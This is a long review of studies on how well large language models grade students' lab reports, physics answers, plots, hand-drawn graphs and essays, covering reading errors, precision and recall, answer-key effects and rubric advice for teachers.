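This suggests that GPT-5.4 could often judge the material properly once it had access to it. The method can't be used to find errors, though, because it relied on the researchers already knowing which comments were invalid and where the missing evidence was. They don't report how many cases they tried, and they didn't change any marks as a result.

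*Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (Zammel, Soares and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly distorted velocity graph that had received full marks from GPT-5.1. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to review the grade, its review mentioned that the zero line was unclear but addressed the broken and branching curves only after the researchers pointed them out. This was an informal conversation about one graph, but a teacher who asks a chatbot to double-check a grade can't assume it will find what the first grader overlooked.

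### Other reasons for the weak agreement

GPT-5.4 gave lower marks than the instructors, probably in part because reading errors can make a good report look incomplete. The study cannot show how much of the gap these errors explain.

Only one instructor marked each report, so nobody knows how closely a second instructor would have agreed. In Cincinnati, the teaching assistants' marks agreed poorly with those of trained raters. If the marks of two Montevideo instructors who graded the same reports correlated at 0.5, even a grader that always knew a report's true quality would be expected to correlate with a single instructor at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5. Compared with that maximum, a correlation of 0.38 would still be weak but less alarming.

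The instructors' marks averaged 8.63 out of 10, so they were probably also close together, which would lower the correlation, as may have happened in Cincinnati. Abreu and colleagues do not give the standard deviation of the marks, so readers cannot tell whether giving every report the same mark would have produced a smaller error than 1.01.

The researchers also graded each report only once with GPT-5.4, so some of the disagreement may be random variation between runs.

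The classification of the invalid comments is a further problem. In every row of the table, admitted and hidden reading errors together account for all or nearly all of them, which implies that GPT-5.4 almost never misjudged text it had received intact. That would be surprising, and the result may come from the classification itself, which had no separate category for reasoning errors. Two of the study's authors classified the comments, and they do not report how often they agreed before discussing their differences.

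The model that Abbi and colleagues used in Marrakech came close to the instructors' marks without seeing any graphs, so grading from extracted text does not always lead to weak agreement. That model had reference solutions, while the Montevideo instructions, as Abreu and colleagues describe them, contained a rubric and a checklist. In *Grading Handwritten Engineering Exams with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Perš, Muhovič and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy fell when they removed the reference solution. But their models then became too generous, whereas GPT-5.4 was too harsh, so a missing reference solution cannot be the whole explanation for the weak agreement in Montevideo.

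### Which criteria to delegate

In September 2026, three of the researchers drew on their experience to advise teachers in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Experimental Physics Laboratory Reports* (Abreu, Stari and Martí, 2026). They recommend that teachers use the model's marks to decide where to look and set every final grade themselves. Their advice differs by criterion.

| Criterion | What the teacher should do with the model's feedback |
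|---|---|
| Objectives | Accept it after a general review; this is the safest criterion to delegate |
| Theoretical background | Check it by hand, especially formulas and notation |
| Experimental setup | Verify any comment about pictures or diagrams of the apparatus |
| Data analysis | Give this priority, and check calculations, units, graphs and uncertainties |
| Conclusions | Compare the conclusion with the graphs it refers to before accepting the score |
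| Overall assessment | Use it only for orientation |

This matches the results of the second trial, but it also shows that teachers can delegate little of the work. They can accept feedback after a general review only for objectives, which account for just 9% of the comments. Theoretical background, data analysis and conclusions account for about half. Even for objectives, 13% of the comments were superficial, the highest share of any criterion. Those comments won't mislead students, but they won't help them much. Neither trial measured how much time teachers would save after these checks.

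Abreu and colleagues also recommend writing rubric criteria that a grader can observe and verify, and requiring the model to support every score by citing specific text in the report. This requirement should reduce comments such as "the theory is present", and it would make some hidden errors easier to find. If the comment about the uncertainty formula had quoted the formula as s/N, a teacher or student could have compared it with the PDF and seen that the root was missing. Quoting the formula would not have prevented the error, because the model would have copied it from the damaged text.

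They also suggest telling the model to say when it cannot verify something, which should lead it to admit some failures instead of making plausible guesses. Students can help by submitting high-resolution PDFs, writing equations in their word processor's equation editor instead of pasting them in as images, and putting legible axes, units and legends inside each graph. These changes take little effort, and legible graphs are good practice anyway. But a course that adopts them should tell students why, because otherwise a student who ignores the formatting advice may lose physics marks over formatting.

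For large courses, Abreu and colleagues propose a three-stage workflow. First, the model comments on all reports in a batch. Someone then identifies the comments that are superficial, invalid or based on hard-to-read evidence. Finally, the teacher checks those cases against the original report and, if necessary, discusses them with the model.

The middle stage is the weak point. Admitted errors and many superficial comments are easy to pick out, but hidden errors are not, because the wrong comment about s/N would look like one of the good ones. To catch hidden errors, a teacher would have to check some comments that look fine, preferably criticisms of formulas, numbers and graphs, where the second trial found most of the problems.

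Abreu and colleagues also think the model could help find difficulties that many students share, so that a teacher can discuss them with the whole class. Reading errors could distort these findings too. If the software drops the root sign from 20 reports, the summary may wrongly list 20 pairs as misunderstanding the uncertainty of the mean. The teacher should check a few of the reports before planning a lesson around such a finding.

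### Models that read the pages directly

Newer systems often give the model an image of each page, which avoids the extraction step that caused many problems in Montevideo. Nobody seems to have repeated the Montevideo comparison with page images. The closest test with lab reports is the University of Birmingham's *Exploring AI for Marking Chemistry Reports*. Staff first extracted the text from students' PDFs and got feedback that was limited and often misleading. When they uploaded the original PDFs to an OpenAI service, the model recognised headings, tables, figures and chemical formulae, and its feedback came closer to what a human marker might write.

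The university then used the second method on about 220 reports from a live course, after telling students that AI would help produce the feedback. The script took under five minutes, compared with an estimated 18 hours by hand, although about 1% of the files failed to load. The feedback still lacked the depth of a subject expert's. Birmingham gives no figures for accuracy or agreement with markers, so its results support the Montevideo diagnosis only in a general way.

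The measurements come from handwritten exam answers, which are shorter than lab reports and usually have a known solution. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, found in preliminary tests that models did consistently better with images than with text from character-recognition software, particularly for diagrams. They also had models grade entirely correct handwritten physics solutions, where any lost mark must be a false flag. The models that could read images made almost no errors on these.

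The models made many more grading errors on solutions with mistakes. In one, the student used 0.16 m for a distance given in the question as 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small slip and gave 4 marks out of 5, while the human marker gave 1. The model had read the number correctly, and the disagreement was over how many marks to deduct.

AI graders still have trouble with drawings. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 grade handwritten computer graphics exams and then checked its comments. Where students had lost marks, 92.8% of the comments were accurate, but only 3 of the 11 comments on drawings were. Some of these seemed to be based on the student's written notes rather than the drawing. The model also sometimes treated a crossed-out answer as the final one. Eleven comments are too few for a precise rate, and AlGhamdi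 did all the checking alone. Still, the problem could matter for lab reports, which may contain half a dozen graphs and diagrams.

Models can also misread page images. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) reports that the model omitted or miscopied parts of the work when photographs were blurry. In one case, a student uploaded a rotated page and the model invented a correct answer. The student has little reason to report an error like this because it is in their favour, and a teacher who reviews only low marks will not see it.

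Grading student work in smaller pieces may help. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) describes a system that crops each answer out of a scanned exam and has Gemini 3.8 Flash judge one answer at a time against yes-or-no criteria. Its marks on four mathematics exams correlated with the human marks at 0.92 to 0.97. This resembles what worked in the Montevideo chats, where the researchers directed the model to one criterion and one piece of evidence. But exam answers sit in fixed boxes on a printed form, and in a lab report the software would first have to find the table, graph and paragraph that belong together.

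A model that reads a report correctly may still mark it very differently from a teacher. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models grade 56 student data projects that teaching assistants had already marked. The models received the projects as source files, in which formulas are typed as code, so extraction could not drop a root sign, but they did not see the figures. Every model gave lower marks on average than the assistants, by 10 points out of 100 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 48 for GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model than the one used in Montevideo. Correlations with the assistants' marks ranged from 0.46 to 0.74.

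## Finding errors in students' experiment plans, data and conclusions

A model can read every symbol in a lab report correctly and still miss that the experiment could not have answered the student's question. Bewersdorff, Seßler and colleagues (2023) tested how well models notice such faults in *Assessing Student Errors in Experimentation Using Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models*. They built a system on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and compared its judgments with those of human raters on 65 experimentation protocols, which are short lab reports by schoolchildren.

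In *Towards Adaptive Feedback with AI* (Seßler, Bewersdorff and colleagues, 2025), 37 students in grades six to eight at German secondary schools wrote the protocols. They had to find out what yeast needs to produce carbon dioxide, or what makes the scales of a pine cone close. Each protocol has sections for the hypothesis, materials, a sketch of the setup, the procedure, the observations and the result. The system looked for 16 mistakes that students commonly make in such experiments.

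### What makes a control trial hard to check

Bewersdorff and colleagues measured accuracy, the share of verdicts on which the system and the raters agreed. It varied widely between mistakes.

| What the system had to decide | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Does the hypothesis name only an expected observation? | 0.90 |
| Did the student change the trials during the investigation? | 1.00 |
| Did the student run a valid test trial? | 0.82 |
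| Did the student run a valid control trial? | 0.60 |

A hypothesis should be about the dependent variable, the quantity the experiment measures to see whether something has an effect. In the yeast experiment, that is carbon dioxide production. A student who predicts only that "the balloon will get bigger" has described what they expect to see without mentioning carbon dioxide. A grader can usually spot this mistake from a single sentence.

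To check a control trial, the grader has to work out which factor the student is testing, list what went into each trial, and look for two trials that differ only in that factor. Suppose a student thinks that yeast needs sugar and fills a bottle with yeast, warm water and sugar as the test trial. A valid control is a second bottle with yeast and equally warm water but no sugar. A second bottle with yeast and cold water looks like a control, but it differs in both sugar and temperature. Another student may have a valid control without ever using the word, and the details may be spread over the materials list, the sketch and the procedure.

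GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so these figures describe what a tool could do in 2023. The protocols are public and rerunning them with a current model would be cheap, but nobody seems to have published a rerun. The order of difficulty may still hold, though. In Montevideo, GPT-5.4's comments were also least reliable where it had to combine evidence from several parts of a report.

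Once a tool has found a mistake, it still has to explain it. Seßler and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for its low cost, told it which mistake a protocol contained, and had it write feedback for the student. Eleven practising or trainee teachers and five science education researchers wrote feedback on the same 109 mistakes, which came from 40 protocols. Four raters then scored all the texts without knowing who had written them.

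The model averaged 3.78 out of 5 across six qualities, including tone and clarity, compared with 3.81 for the teachers and 3.83 for the researchers. It did significantly worse on only one quality, describing the mistake in the context of the student's own work, where it scored 3.05, compared with 3.52 for the teachers and 3.62 for the researchers.

In the case with the widest gap, a student predicted that a pine cone closes at low temperatures and without light, which mixes two variables. The model correctly advised testing cold and darkness in separate experiments but didn't explain what was wrong with the hypothesis. The raters gave the feedback 5 for suggesting next steps and 1 for describing the mistake. A student could follow this advice and still write the same kind of hypothesis next time.

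The model and the teachers also had trouble describing different mistakes. Ratings of their descriptions of the same mistakes had a rank correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.41 for teachers and researchers. A teacher therefore can't easily guess which mistakes the model will describe badly.

### How a tool with 90% accuracy can be wrong half the time

A teacher cannot work out from a tool's accuracy alone how many of its criticisms are false. For example, if 10 of 100 lab reports lacked a valid control, a tool that correctly judged 90% of the faulty reports and 90% of the sound ones would flag 9 faulty reports and 9 sound ones. Its accuracy would be 90%, but half of its 18 flags would be false.

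Two other measures bring this out. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of real faults that the tool finds:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 9 / (9 + 9) = 0.50
- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90

TP (true positives) is the number of correct flags, FP (false positives) the number of false flags and FN (false negatives) the number of misses. A tool that never flagged anything would also be 90% accurate in this class, but its recall would be 0.

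Precision depends on how common the fault is, even if the tool itself does not change.

| Faulty reports out of 100 | Correct flags, on average | False flags, on average | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 0.16 |

If a teacher spends a lesson on controls and most students then get them right, a larger share of the tool's flags about controls will be wrong. Precision (the share of flags that are correct) measured in one class may therefore be very different in another.

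How much the false flags matter depends on who receives them. A teacher who checks the 18 flagged reports instead of all 100 will find 9 of the 10 faults, which is a good use of time. If the flags go straight to students, nine students with valid controls will be told that their controls are missing or wrong.

False flags also add up over a long list of checks. If a tool runs 16 checks on a flawless protocol, each with a 10% chance of a false flag, it will raise 1.6 false flags on average. If the checks err independently, the student has only a 19% chance (0.9 to the power of 16) of getting no false flags.

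The same problem makes the German figures hard to interpret. The raters found 159 mistakes in the 65 protocols. If each of the 16 types of mistake counts at most once per protocol, they made 1,040 judgments and found a mistake in 15% of them. A system that never reported a mistake would have agreed with them 85% of the time. So an accuracy of 0.82 on test trials is good if half the students made the mistake and poor if only a tenth did. Even a perfect score can mean little, because some mistakes occurred only once in the sample, as Seßler and colleagues note.

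All these calculations treat the human verdict as correct, although some student work is ambiguous. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, propose having a separate pair of people mark the same work to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task. They treat a score one level off as a borderline case and a score two or more levels off as a misunderstanding. If people are one level off on 20% of the work and the model on 30%, their formula attributes 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) × 30%, or 12 percentage points, to the task and the other 18 to the model. The split is rough, because if the model and the people each erred on 20%, the formula would still attribute half of the model's errors to the model. Even so, a second pair of markers would have shown whether people also find control trials hard to judge.

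### Counting skills in students' lab notes

A tool that makes many mistakes on individual reports may still describe a whole class fairly well. Fussell, Flynn and colleagues (2025) tested this at Cornell University and Imperial College London in *Comparing Large Language Models for supervised analysis of students' lab notes*. They analyzed notes that groups of three or four Cornell students typed during introductory physics labs, including one on the pendulum. They looked for sentences that compared quantities numerically, such as two measured periods, or proposed further measurements or improvements.

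People labelled every sentence in 205 sets of notes. Two of them labelled some of the same notes, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for comparisons and 0.78 for proposals. The researchers then trained models on these labels and ran three of them on 468 sets of notes. The smallest detected only which words a sentence contained and had about 4,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). The others were the language models BERT, with 110 million parameters, and LLaMA 3, with 8 billion.

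All three models showed comparisons becoming more common from the first pendulum session to the second, where the lab instructions asked for them. Comparisons then became less common but stayed above the level of the first session. The models' estimates differed, often by more than their estimated uncertainties, and the word-based model gave the highest figure for every session.

Models can show the same trend but report different amounts because their error rates differ. If a share E of the work has some feature, a tool will report the share E × P₁ + (1 − E) × P₂, where P₁ is its recall and P₂ is its rate of false flags on work without the feature. The tool in the invented class has a P₁ of 0.9 and a P₂ of 0.1, so it reports 18% when the true share is 10% and 34% when the true share is 30%. It gets the direction right but overstates both levels and shrinks a rise of 20 points to 16.

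Instructors who know their tool's error rates can reverse the formula: (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) gives the true rate of 10%. This corrects the total but doesn't show which flags are false. When Fussell and colleagues applied such a correction, their three models still did not fully agree. They suspect that error rates differ between labs. If so, a correction worked out on pendulum notes may not work for notes on springs.

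They also tried LLaMA 3 without training it on their labels, giving it only instructions and four examples. This setup is closer to how a teacher uses a chatbot, and it had by far the lowest accuracy. The version they used is much smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots, so the result is weak evidence of how those would perform. All the models judged each sentence on its own, without the surrounding text or any images.

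Fussell and colleagues also cite earlier research in which some models judged strong students' work more accurately than weak students' work, because wrong answers vary more than correct ones. If that holds for lab reports, a tool for finding errors will be least accurate on the reports with the most errors.

Even a trend can mislead if a model errs differently on the groups a teacher wants to compare. The evidence comes from essays. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), language models rescored writing from a trial with 5,494 first- and second-graders, some of whom had received lessons meant to improve their arguments. Trained raters had scored the claim, evidence and conclusion, and their scores gave an effect of 0.44 for social studies writing. Scores from Gpt-oss-120B, the model that agreed best with the raters, had a correlation of 0.73 with theirs but gave a rather modest effect. If a model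 marks the pupils who had the lessons slightly too low, the lessons will look less useful than they were.

### Keywords instead of reasoning

A student can also use all the right words without understanding how they fit together. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) examined whether a model can detect this. They used middle-school students' short written answers to 12 science questions, not lab reports. They had an open model called Mixtral write its own rubric for each question and compared its rules with human-written ones.

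One question asked students to explain how heating water changes its temperature and the movement of its molecules. When the researchers showed Mixtral some graded answers, it wrote grading rules that only required the answer to show the water molecules, and their kinetic energy, before and after heating. A student could satisfy both rules without explaining that heated molecules move faster. Across the 12 questions, the match between Mixtral's rules and the human ones, measured by F1, fell from 0.66 without graded answers to 0.35 with them. F1 is 2pr / (p + r), where p is precision and r is recall.

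Mixtral's scoring accuracy fell only from 49.4% with the better rules to 48.4% with the worse ones. Wu and colleagues point out that students who mention the keywords probably understand the explanation, so checking for keywords can produce the right score for most answers. This shortcut stops working once students learn that the keywords are enough. A teacher who only compared the tool's scores with human scores would not discover the problem until then.

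Overall accuracy was low. Mixtral got about 34% of the scores right without a rubric and about 50% with one written by humans. The questions had two or three possible scores, in equal numbers, so guessing would have got between a third and a half right.

In the University of Georgia's account of the study, co-author Xiaoming Zhai calls the underlying tendency "over-inferring". When a student mentions that the temperature rises, the model infers that the student knows the particles move faster, which a human teacher could not conclude from the answer. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers studied the rules that Mixtral wrote and did not trace how it arrived at individual scores. In the later *AutoSCORE* system, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, several cooperating models identify the parts of an answer that the rubric asks for, which should make the basis for a score easier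 to see.

Newer models still sometimes give credit for vague answers. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) counted the physics answers that got zero from the human marker but full marks from all five models. There were 13 when the models had no reference solution and two when they had one. A reference solution therefore seems to help, but few teachers can write one for a lab report, because each group of students has its own data.

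GPT-5.4 left similar comments on the reaction-time reports in Montevideo. In one, it wrote that "histograms are presented and a Gaussian is mentioned", without checking them against the rubric. Abreu and colleagues counted this comment as superficial. But some of their examples of well-founded comments also only confirm that something is there, such as a calculation of uncertainty by partial derivatives, which could still contain an arithmetic mistake.

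### Checking conclusions against data

The most direct evidence on whether a model can recognize when a student's conclusion doesn't follow from the data also comes from Montevideo, where the researchers judged 85% of GPT-5.4's comments on conclusions correct. This figure resembles precision but includes praise, so a model that approved every conclusion would also score well if most were sound. Recall is unknown because the researchers did not regrade the reports.

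Abreu and colleagues advise teachers to avoid criteria that a grader can assess only by reading the whole report. One example is "The conclusion follows from the data," which a teacher can break into smaller criteria. For the pendulum, the rubric could ask whether the conclusion quotes the periods at both angles with their uncertainties, whether these match the table, and whether the difference between the periods, divided by their combined uncertainty, supports the student's claim. Both a model and a teacher checking its work could verify each of these.

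Researchers have measured both precision and recall on published research papers. Professionals wrote these papers and reviewers checked them, so their mistakes are probably subtler than those in student reports, and their layout is more uniform.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to build a checker for papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. One model looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and claims that contradict the reported results. A second model reviews the list and removes false positives. In 60 papers, the checker reported 316 mistakes, and the researchers confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83%.

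To measure how many mistakes an AI checker catches, researchers planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, including 67% of those in formulas and 56% of those in the text. It found 62% in the category that includes mismatches between a table or figure and the text, which comes closest to a conclusion that contradicts the data.

If both figures held for the same set of papers, then for every 100 real mistakes, a checker would find 60 and raise about 12 false flags. It may do worse on lab reports. Bianchi and colleagues avoided files that software reads badly by choosing venues with single-column papers and leaving out files larger than 10 MB. They tested precision only on papers in which the checker had already reported a potentially serious mistake. They also told it to ignore the choice of experimental design, so the results don't show whether it can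 spot missing controls.

The checker was not as good at judging which mistakes mattered. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, it marked 76 as potentially serious and the researchers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. A student who got a similar list might spend time fixing a trivial mistake and not the one that undermines the conclusion.

GPT-5 did worse on *FLAWS* (2025), a test that let models name up to ten passages that might contain an error in a research paper. GPT-5 was the best model tested, and its candidates included the right passage in 39.1% of cases. The two tests used different errors and counted success differently, so the gap between 39% and 60% doesn't mean either result is wrong. Both tests also predate GPT-5.4, and newer models may find more errors.

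*FLAWS* cites controlled studies in which expert human reviewers also overlooked major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. Teachers miss errors too, and they will probably read a report less carefully if a tool has already passed it. A tool with 60% recall would pass four in ten of the reports that contain a single serious mistake.

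## Marking physics plots, exam answers and essays

A lab report contains calculations, graphs and written argument, and a model may mark one of these well and another badly. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, physicists at Durham University had five models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) mark answers to short questions, essays and plots that people had already marked. The models ranked the plots in nearly the same order as the human markers did and were fairly close on the short questions, but their ranking of the essays was almost unrelated to the human one.

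| Work | Amount | Who produced it | Human markers | What the models received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | 771 answers | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | The 22 people who set the questions | No solution |
| School and textbook questions | 1,151 answers | GPT-3.5 | 3, by majority vote | No solution, the correct one or a false one |
| Essays | 275 essays in 55 scripts | People and AI models | 5 | No guidance, guidance, or guidance with marked samples |
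| Plots | 1,400 plots in 100 submissions | Students and AI models | 3 | A scale from 0 to 5 and the notebook leading up to the plot |

The Durham researchers could not use students' exam scripts, so the answers to the questions came from older AI models. Real students make different mistakes, which may be harder for a model to judge. The researchers therefore treat their figures for the questions as an upper limit.

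### Short questions with a right and a wrong answer key

On the university exam questions, the models had no solutions to compare the answers with. Their marks had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 with the question setters' marks. The average gap between the two sets of marks was 20% to 25% of the available marks, or about one mark on a question worth four.

The school and textbook questions, most of them worth one or two marks, show how an answer key affects the models' marking. To make the false keys, the researchers had DeepSeek alter each correct answer, for example by doubling it, changing its sign or shifting it by a factor of ten. The table gives results for the average of the five models' marks.

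| What the models received | Average gap, as a share of the available marks | Rank correlation with the human marks |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | 12.7% | 0.849 |
| Correct solution | 8.3% | 0.885 |
| False solution | 31.6% | 0.772 |

For comparison, the human markers differed from their majority verdict by 5.1% on average. This slightly understates their disagreement, because each marker's vote counted towards the majority.

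The false answer keys harmed the grading of correct answers most. On the 652 questions where humans gave full marks, models with a false key deducted 29% to 60% of the marks, depending on the model. With a correct key or none, they deducted about 4% to 12%. The models were largely comparing the answer with the key rather than working out the physics.

The rank correlation fell much less, probably because wrong answers still scored low and many correct ones kept some of their marks. A teacher who checked only how well a tool ranked the class might not notice that the answer key was wrong.

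The models had to return a mark straight away, a harder test than many teachers would set. When the researchers told DeepSeek to reason step by step first, its average gap with the false key fell from 36.9% to 25.3%. But a separate DeepSeek model that reasons by default had a gap of 39.1%, the worst result of any set-up, so more reasoning does not reliably stop a model from following a false key.

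### When all five models contradicted the human mark

The researchers then looked for school and textbook questions on which all five models gave the same verdict and the human verdict was the opposite.

| Solution supplied | Models' mark | Human mark | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full marks | Zero | 13 |
| None | Zero | Full marks | 9 |
| Correct | Full marks | Zero | 2 |
| Correct | Zero | Full marks | 12 |
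| False | Zero | Full marks | 5 |

All 13 over-credited answers were to one-mark numerical questions, and they looked plausible. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 answered about 4.2 million newtons, which is the force from the water alone. The correct answer, 28 million newtons, includes the air pressing down on the surface.

When the models gave too little credit, it was often because they marked too rigidly. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard American football field. GPT-3.5 answered 9.361 yards, and every model marked this as zero, although the textbook answer of 9.4 is the same number rounded. Another question asked roughly how many books a library could hold. The human markers accepted any reasonable estimate, but the models did not.

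Giving the models a correct solution removed most of the over-crediting, because a model can detect a mismatch such as 4.2 million against 28 million. But under-crediting, where the models failed to recognise a right answer, rose from nine questions to 12. The researchers suggest that the models used the solution as a stricter template for rejecting answers.

One of the two answers the models still over-credited was about how to compare a hot water bottle fairly with a heated seed pack. The models accepted a vague reply that the human markers did not. Describing a fair comparison is also part of writing up a method, so the models could be similarly lenient with lab reports.

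The five questions with false keys were all worth more than one mark. The researchers describe them only as multi-step calculations, derivations and data interpretation. In a hypothetical case, a student correctly works out a period of 1.8 seconds, but the altered key has 18, so the student gets no marks, even for the working. Correct answers lost so many marks overall that the count of five understates the effect.

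These cases show that agreement between models is weak evidence that a mark is right. If each of the five models independently misjudged 15% of the questions, all five would be wrong together on about one question in 13,000 (0.15 to the power of 5). When the models were given no solution, all five contradicted the human mark on 22 of 1,151 questions. Either the models make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar material, or some of the human marks were wrong.

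Both probably happened. The models also gave too much credit to a second answer, despite having the solution. That question was about a jug of wine with a cork 2 cm wide pressed into it. In the researchers' paraphrase, it asks for the force on the cork, and the key gives 5,760 newtons. GPT-3.5 answered about 5,882, which the researchers treat as a physics error because it had calculated the force on the whole base of the jug.

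But 5,760 newtons is the weight of nearly 600 kg, far more than anyone could put on a cork by hand. It is a plausible force on the base, because the wine transmits the pressure to the base, which is much wider than the cork. So the answer key also seems to give the force on the base, and GPT-3.5's answer was only 2% away from it. The five models may have been right and the human verdict wrong.

### Plots marked on a scale

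The 1,400 plots came from a Durham module on laboratory skills, in which students write code in a notebook and end each task with a plot. Markers scored each plot from 0 to 5. A 5 meant a scientifically correct and clear plot with sensible axes, units, labels and scale, and a 0 meant a blank, irrelevant or unreadable one. A marker can see most of these features on the page.

Only GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini could read images. The rank correlation with the human marks was 0.84 for GPT-5.2, 0.91 for Claude and 0.88 for Gemini. Out of 70 points per submission, Gemini's marks differed from the human marks by 4.2 points on average, Claude's by 6.6 and GPT-5.2's by 7.1. The human markers differed from one another by 2.4 to 5.2 points, so Gemini was about as close to them as they were to each other.

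These correlations probably overstate how well the grading models would rank the students in a class. The submissions included plots made by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which averaged 40.7 points out of 70, while the students' plots averaged 64.3. If half the submissions came from each source and every student outscored every AI model, a tool that gave all the students one mark and all the AI models a lower one would reach a rank correlation of about 0.87. The real groups presumably overlapped, and the grading models did more than separate them. But a teacher needs to distinguish between students, and the researchers give no correlation for the students' plots alone.

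The models also received the notebook up to the point where the plotting code began, while the human markers saw the compiled submission. In Montevideo, by contrast, GPT-5.4 did not receive the graphs because text extraction had dropped them.

### Graphs that students draw by hand

Models did much worse in 2025 with hand-drawn graphs than with plots made with code, which have straight axes and printed labels. Parsaeifard, Hlosta and Bergamin (2025), in *Automated Grading of Students' Handwritten Graphs*, tested six OpenAI models on economics students' graphs. In tests where only two different grades occurred, the models gave the right one 29% to 53% of the time, so the best of them did about as well as a coin toss. A single teacher set the grades that were treated as correct, and these may also contain mistakes.

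In *Seeing the Big Picture*, Henkel, Roberts and Jaffe (2025) had models mark schoolchildren's mathematics. The models' agreement with the correct marks (kappa) was 0.90 on handwritten arithmetic but 0.20 on drawings. Much of the difficulty was in seeing the drawings. When people described them in words for the models, agreement rose to 0.47, about the level human markers reached with each other. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) similarly found that OpenAI's o4-mini agreed well with teaching assistants on text and reaction equations but less well on calculations and graphs.

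Results have since improved a great deal. In *What a difference two years make*, Kortemeyer (2026) compared three generations of AI marking on the same 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams from ETH Zurich. One question, worth 8 points, asked students to sketch how temperature and entropy change as air passes through an aircraft engine. Kortemeyer measured agreement with R², which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation in the AI's marks explained by a straight-line relationship with the assistants' marks.

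| Study | How the AI received the drawing | R² on the sketch | R² on the whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | As a description in words, by GPT-4V | 0.003 | 0.46 |
| 2025 | As a description in words, by GPT-4o | 0.081 | 0.43 to 0.48 |
| 2026 | As the original pages, by GPT-6 Astra | 0.803 | 0.94 |

In the earlier studies, one model described the sketch and another marked the description, so any curve missing from the description could not be marked. The 2026 system avoided this, but it also had a newer model, a more detailed rubric with 95 yes-or-no criteria, and the worked solutions. Kortemeyer cannot say how much each change contributed. The exam is also public, so it may have been in GPT-6 Astra's training data.

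GPT-6 Astra's marks for the engine problem, which includes the sketch, still needed the most checking. The system recommended human review for parts covering more than half of that problem's marking decisions, compared with 28% to 36% in the other three problems.

Models may also describe the graph a student should have drawn instead of the one the student drew. Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, tested how accurately 11 models from 2025 described schoolchildren's hand-drawn mathematics. On the same problem, all 11 were 6 to 10 percentage points less accurate when the work contained an error. One of the researchers redrew 336 of the images cleanly, but the gap remained in all four models they retested.

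In one case, a student had drawn 12 squares to represent cups of red paint, and a model reported 9, the number in a correct solution. Between 29% and 35% of the four models' wrong descriptions of incorrect work matched what most successful students had drawn. If a model makes the same mistake with a lab graph, it will miss the errors a teacher wants it to find.

Newer models can still make careful distinctions. In tests by Zammel and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra marked a computer-generated graph of a car's position that rose to a narrow peak and then fell. The task required the car to stop for a few seconds, so the graph needed a flat stretch. The model gave 6 points out of 10 and withheld all 4 points for the stop, with the explanation that a turning point is not a period of rest. How the model arrived at partial marks was less clear. It gave one gently bending curve 2.5 points out of 3 for acceleration,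 although the rubric's numerical threshold had no defined meaning on a graph without numbers on its axes.

A more explicit rubric can help. Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, had GPT-5.5 mark sketches of an engine cycle in India's Physics Olympiad. The rubric gave half a point for the correct shape, and the model often awarded it to curves that bent the wrong way, even though it had been given the correct sketch. When the researchers specified in the rubric which lines had to be vertical and how the others had to bend, the model stopped making this mistake in the cases they had identified.

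### Essays that human markers could not rank either

The Durham essays were about 300 words long and covered the history and philosophy of physics, including interpretations of quantum mechanics. The markers graded each script of five essays out of 100.

Without guidance, the average of the models' marks differed from the average human mark by 13.4 points, mostly because the models marked more harshly. Guidance on the course content only reduced the gap to 12.9 points, but then adding sample essays with their human marks reduced it to 3.2. Two human markers differed by 6.8 points on average, so the models might appear to mark better than people.

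But the rank correlation with the human marks was 0.09 without guidance, −0.04 with it and 0.03 with the samples, none of which differs reliably from zero. The samples had taught the models which marks to give overall, but not how to rank the essays.

The sample scripts in the published prompt have marks between 12.2 and 14.2 out of 20, equivalent to 61 to 71 out of 100. They came from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the human marks, so about nine in ten scripts probably fell within that range. If the marks followed a bell curve, a tool that gave every script 66 would be off by only about 2.4 points on average, a smaller error than any of the five models had.

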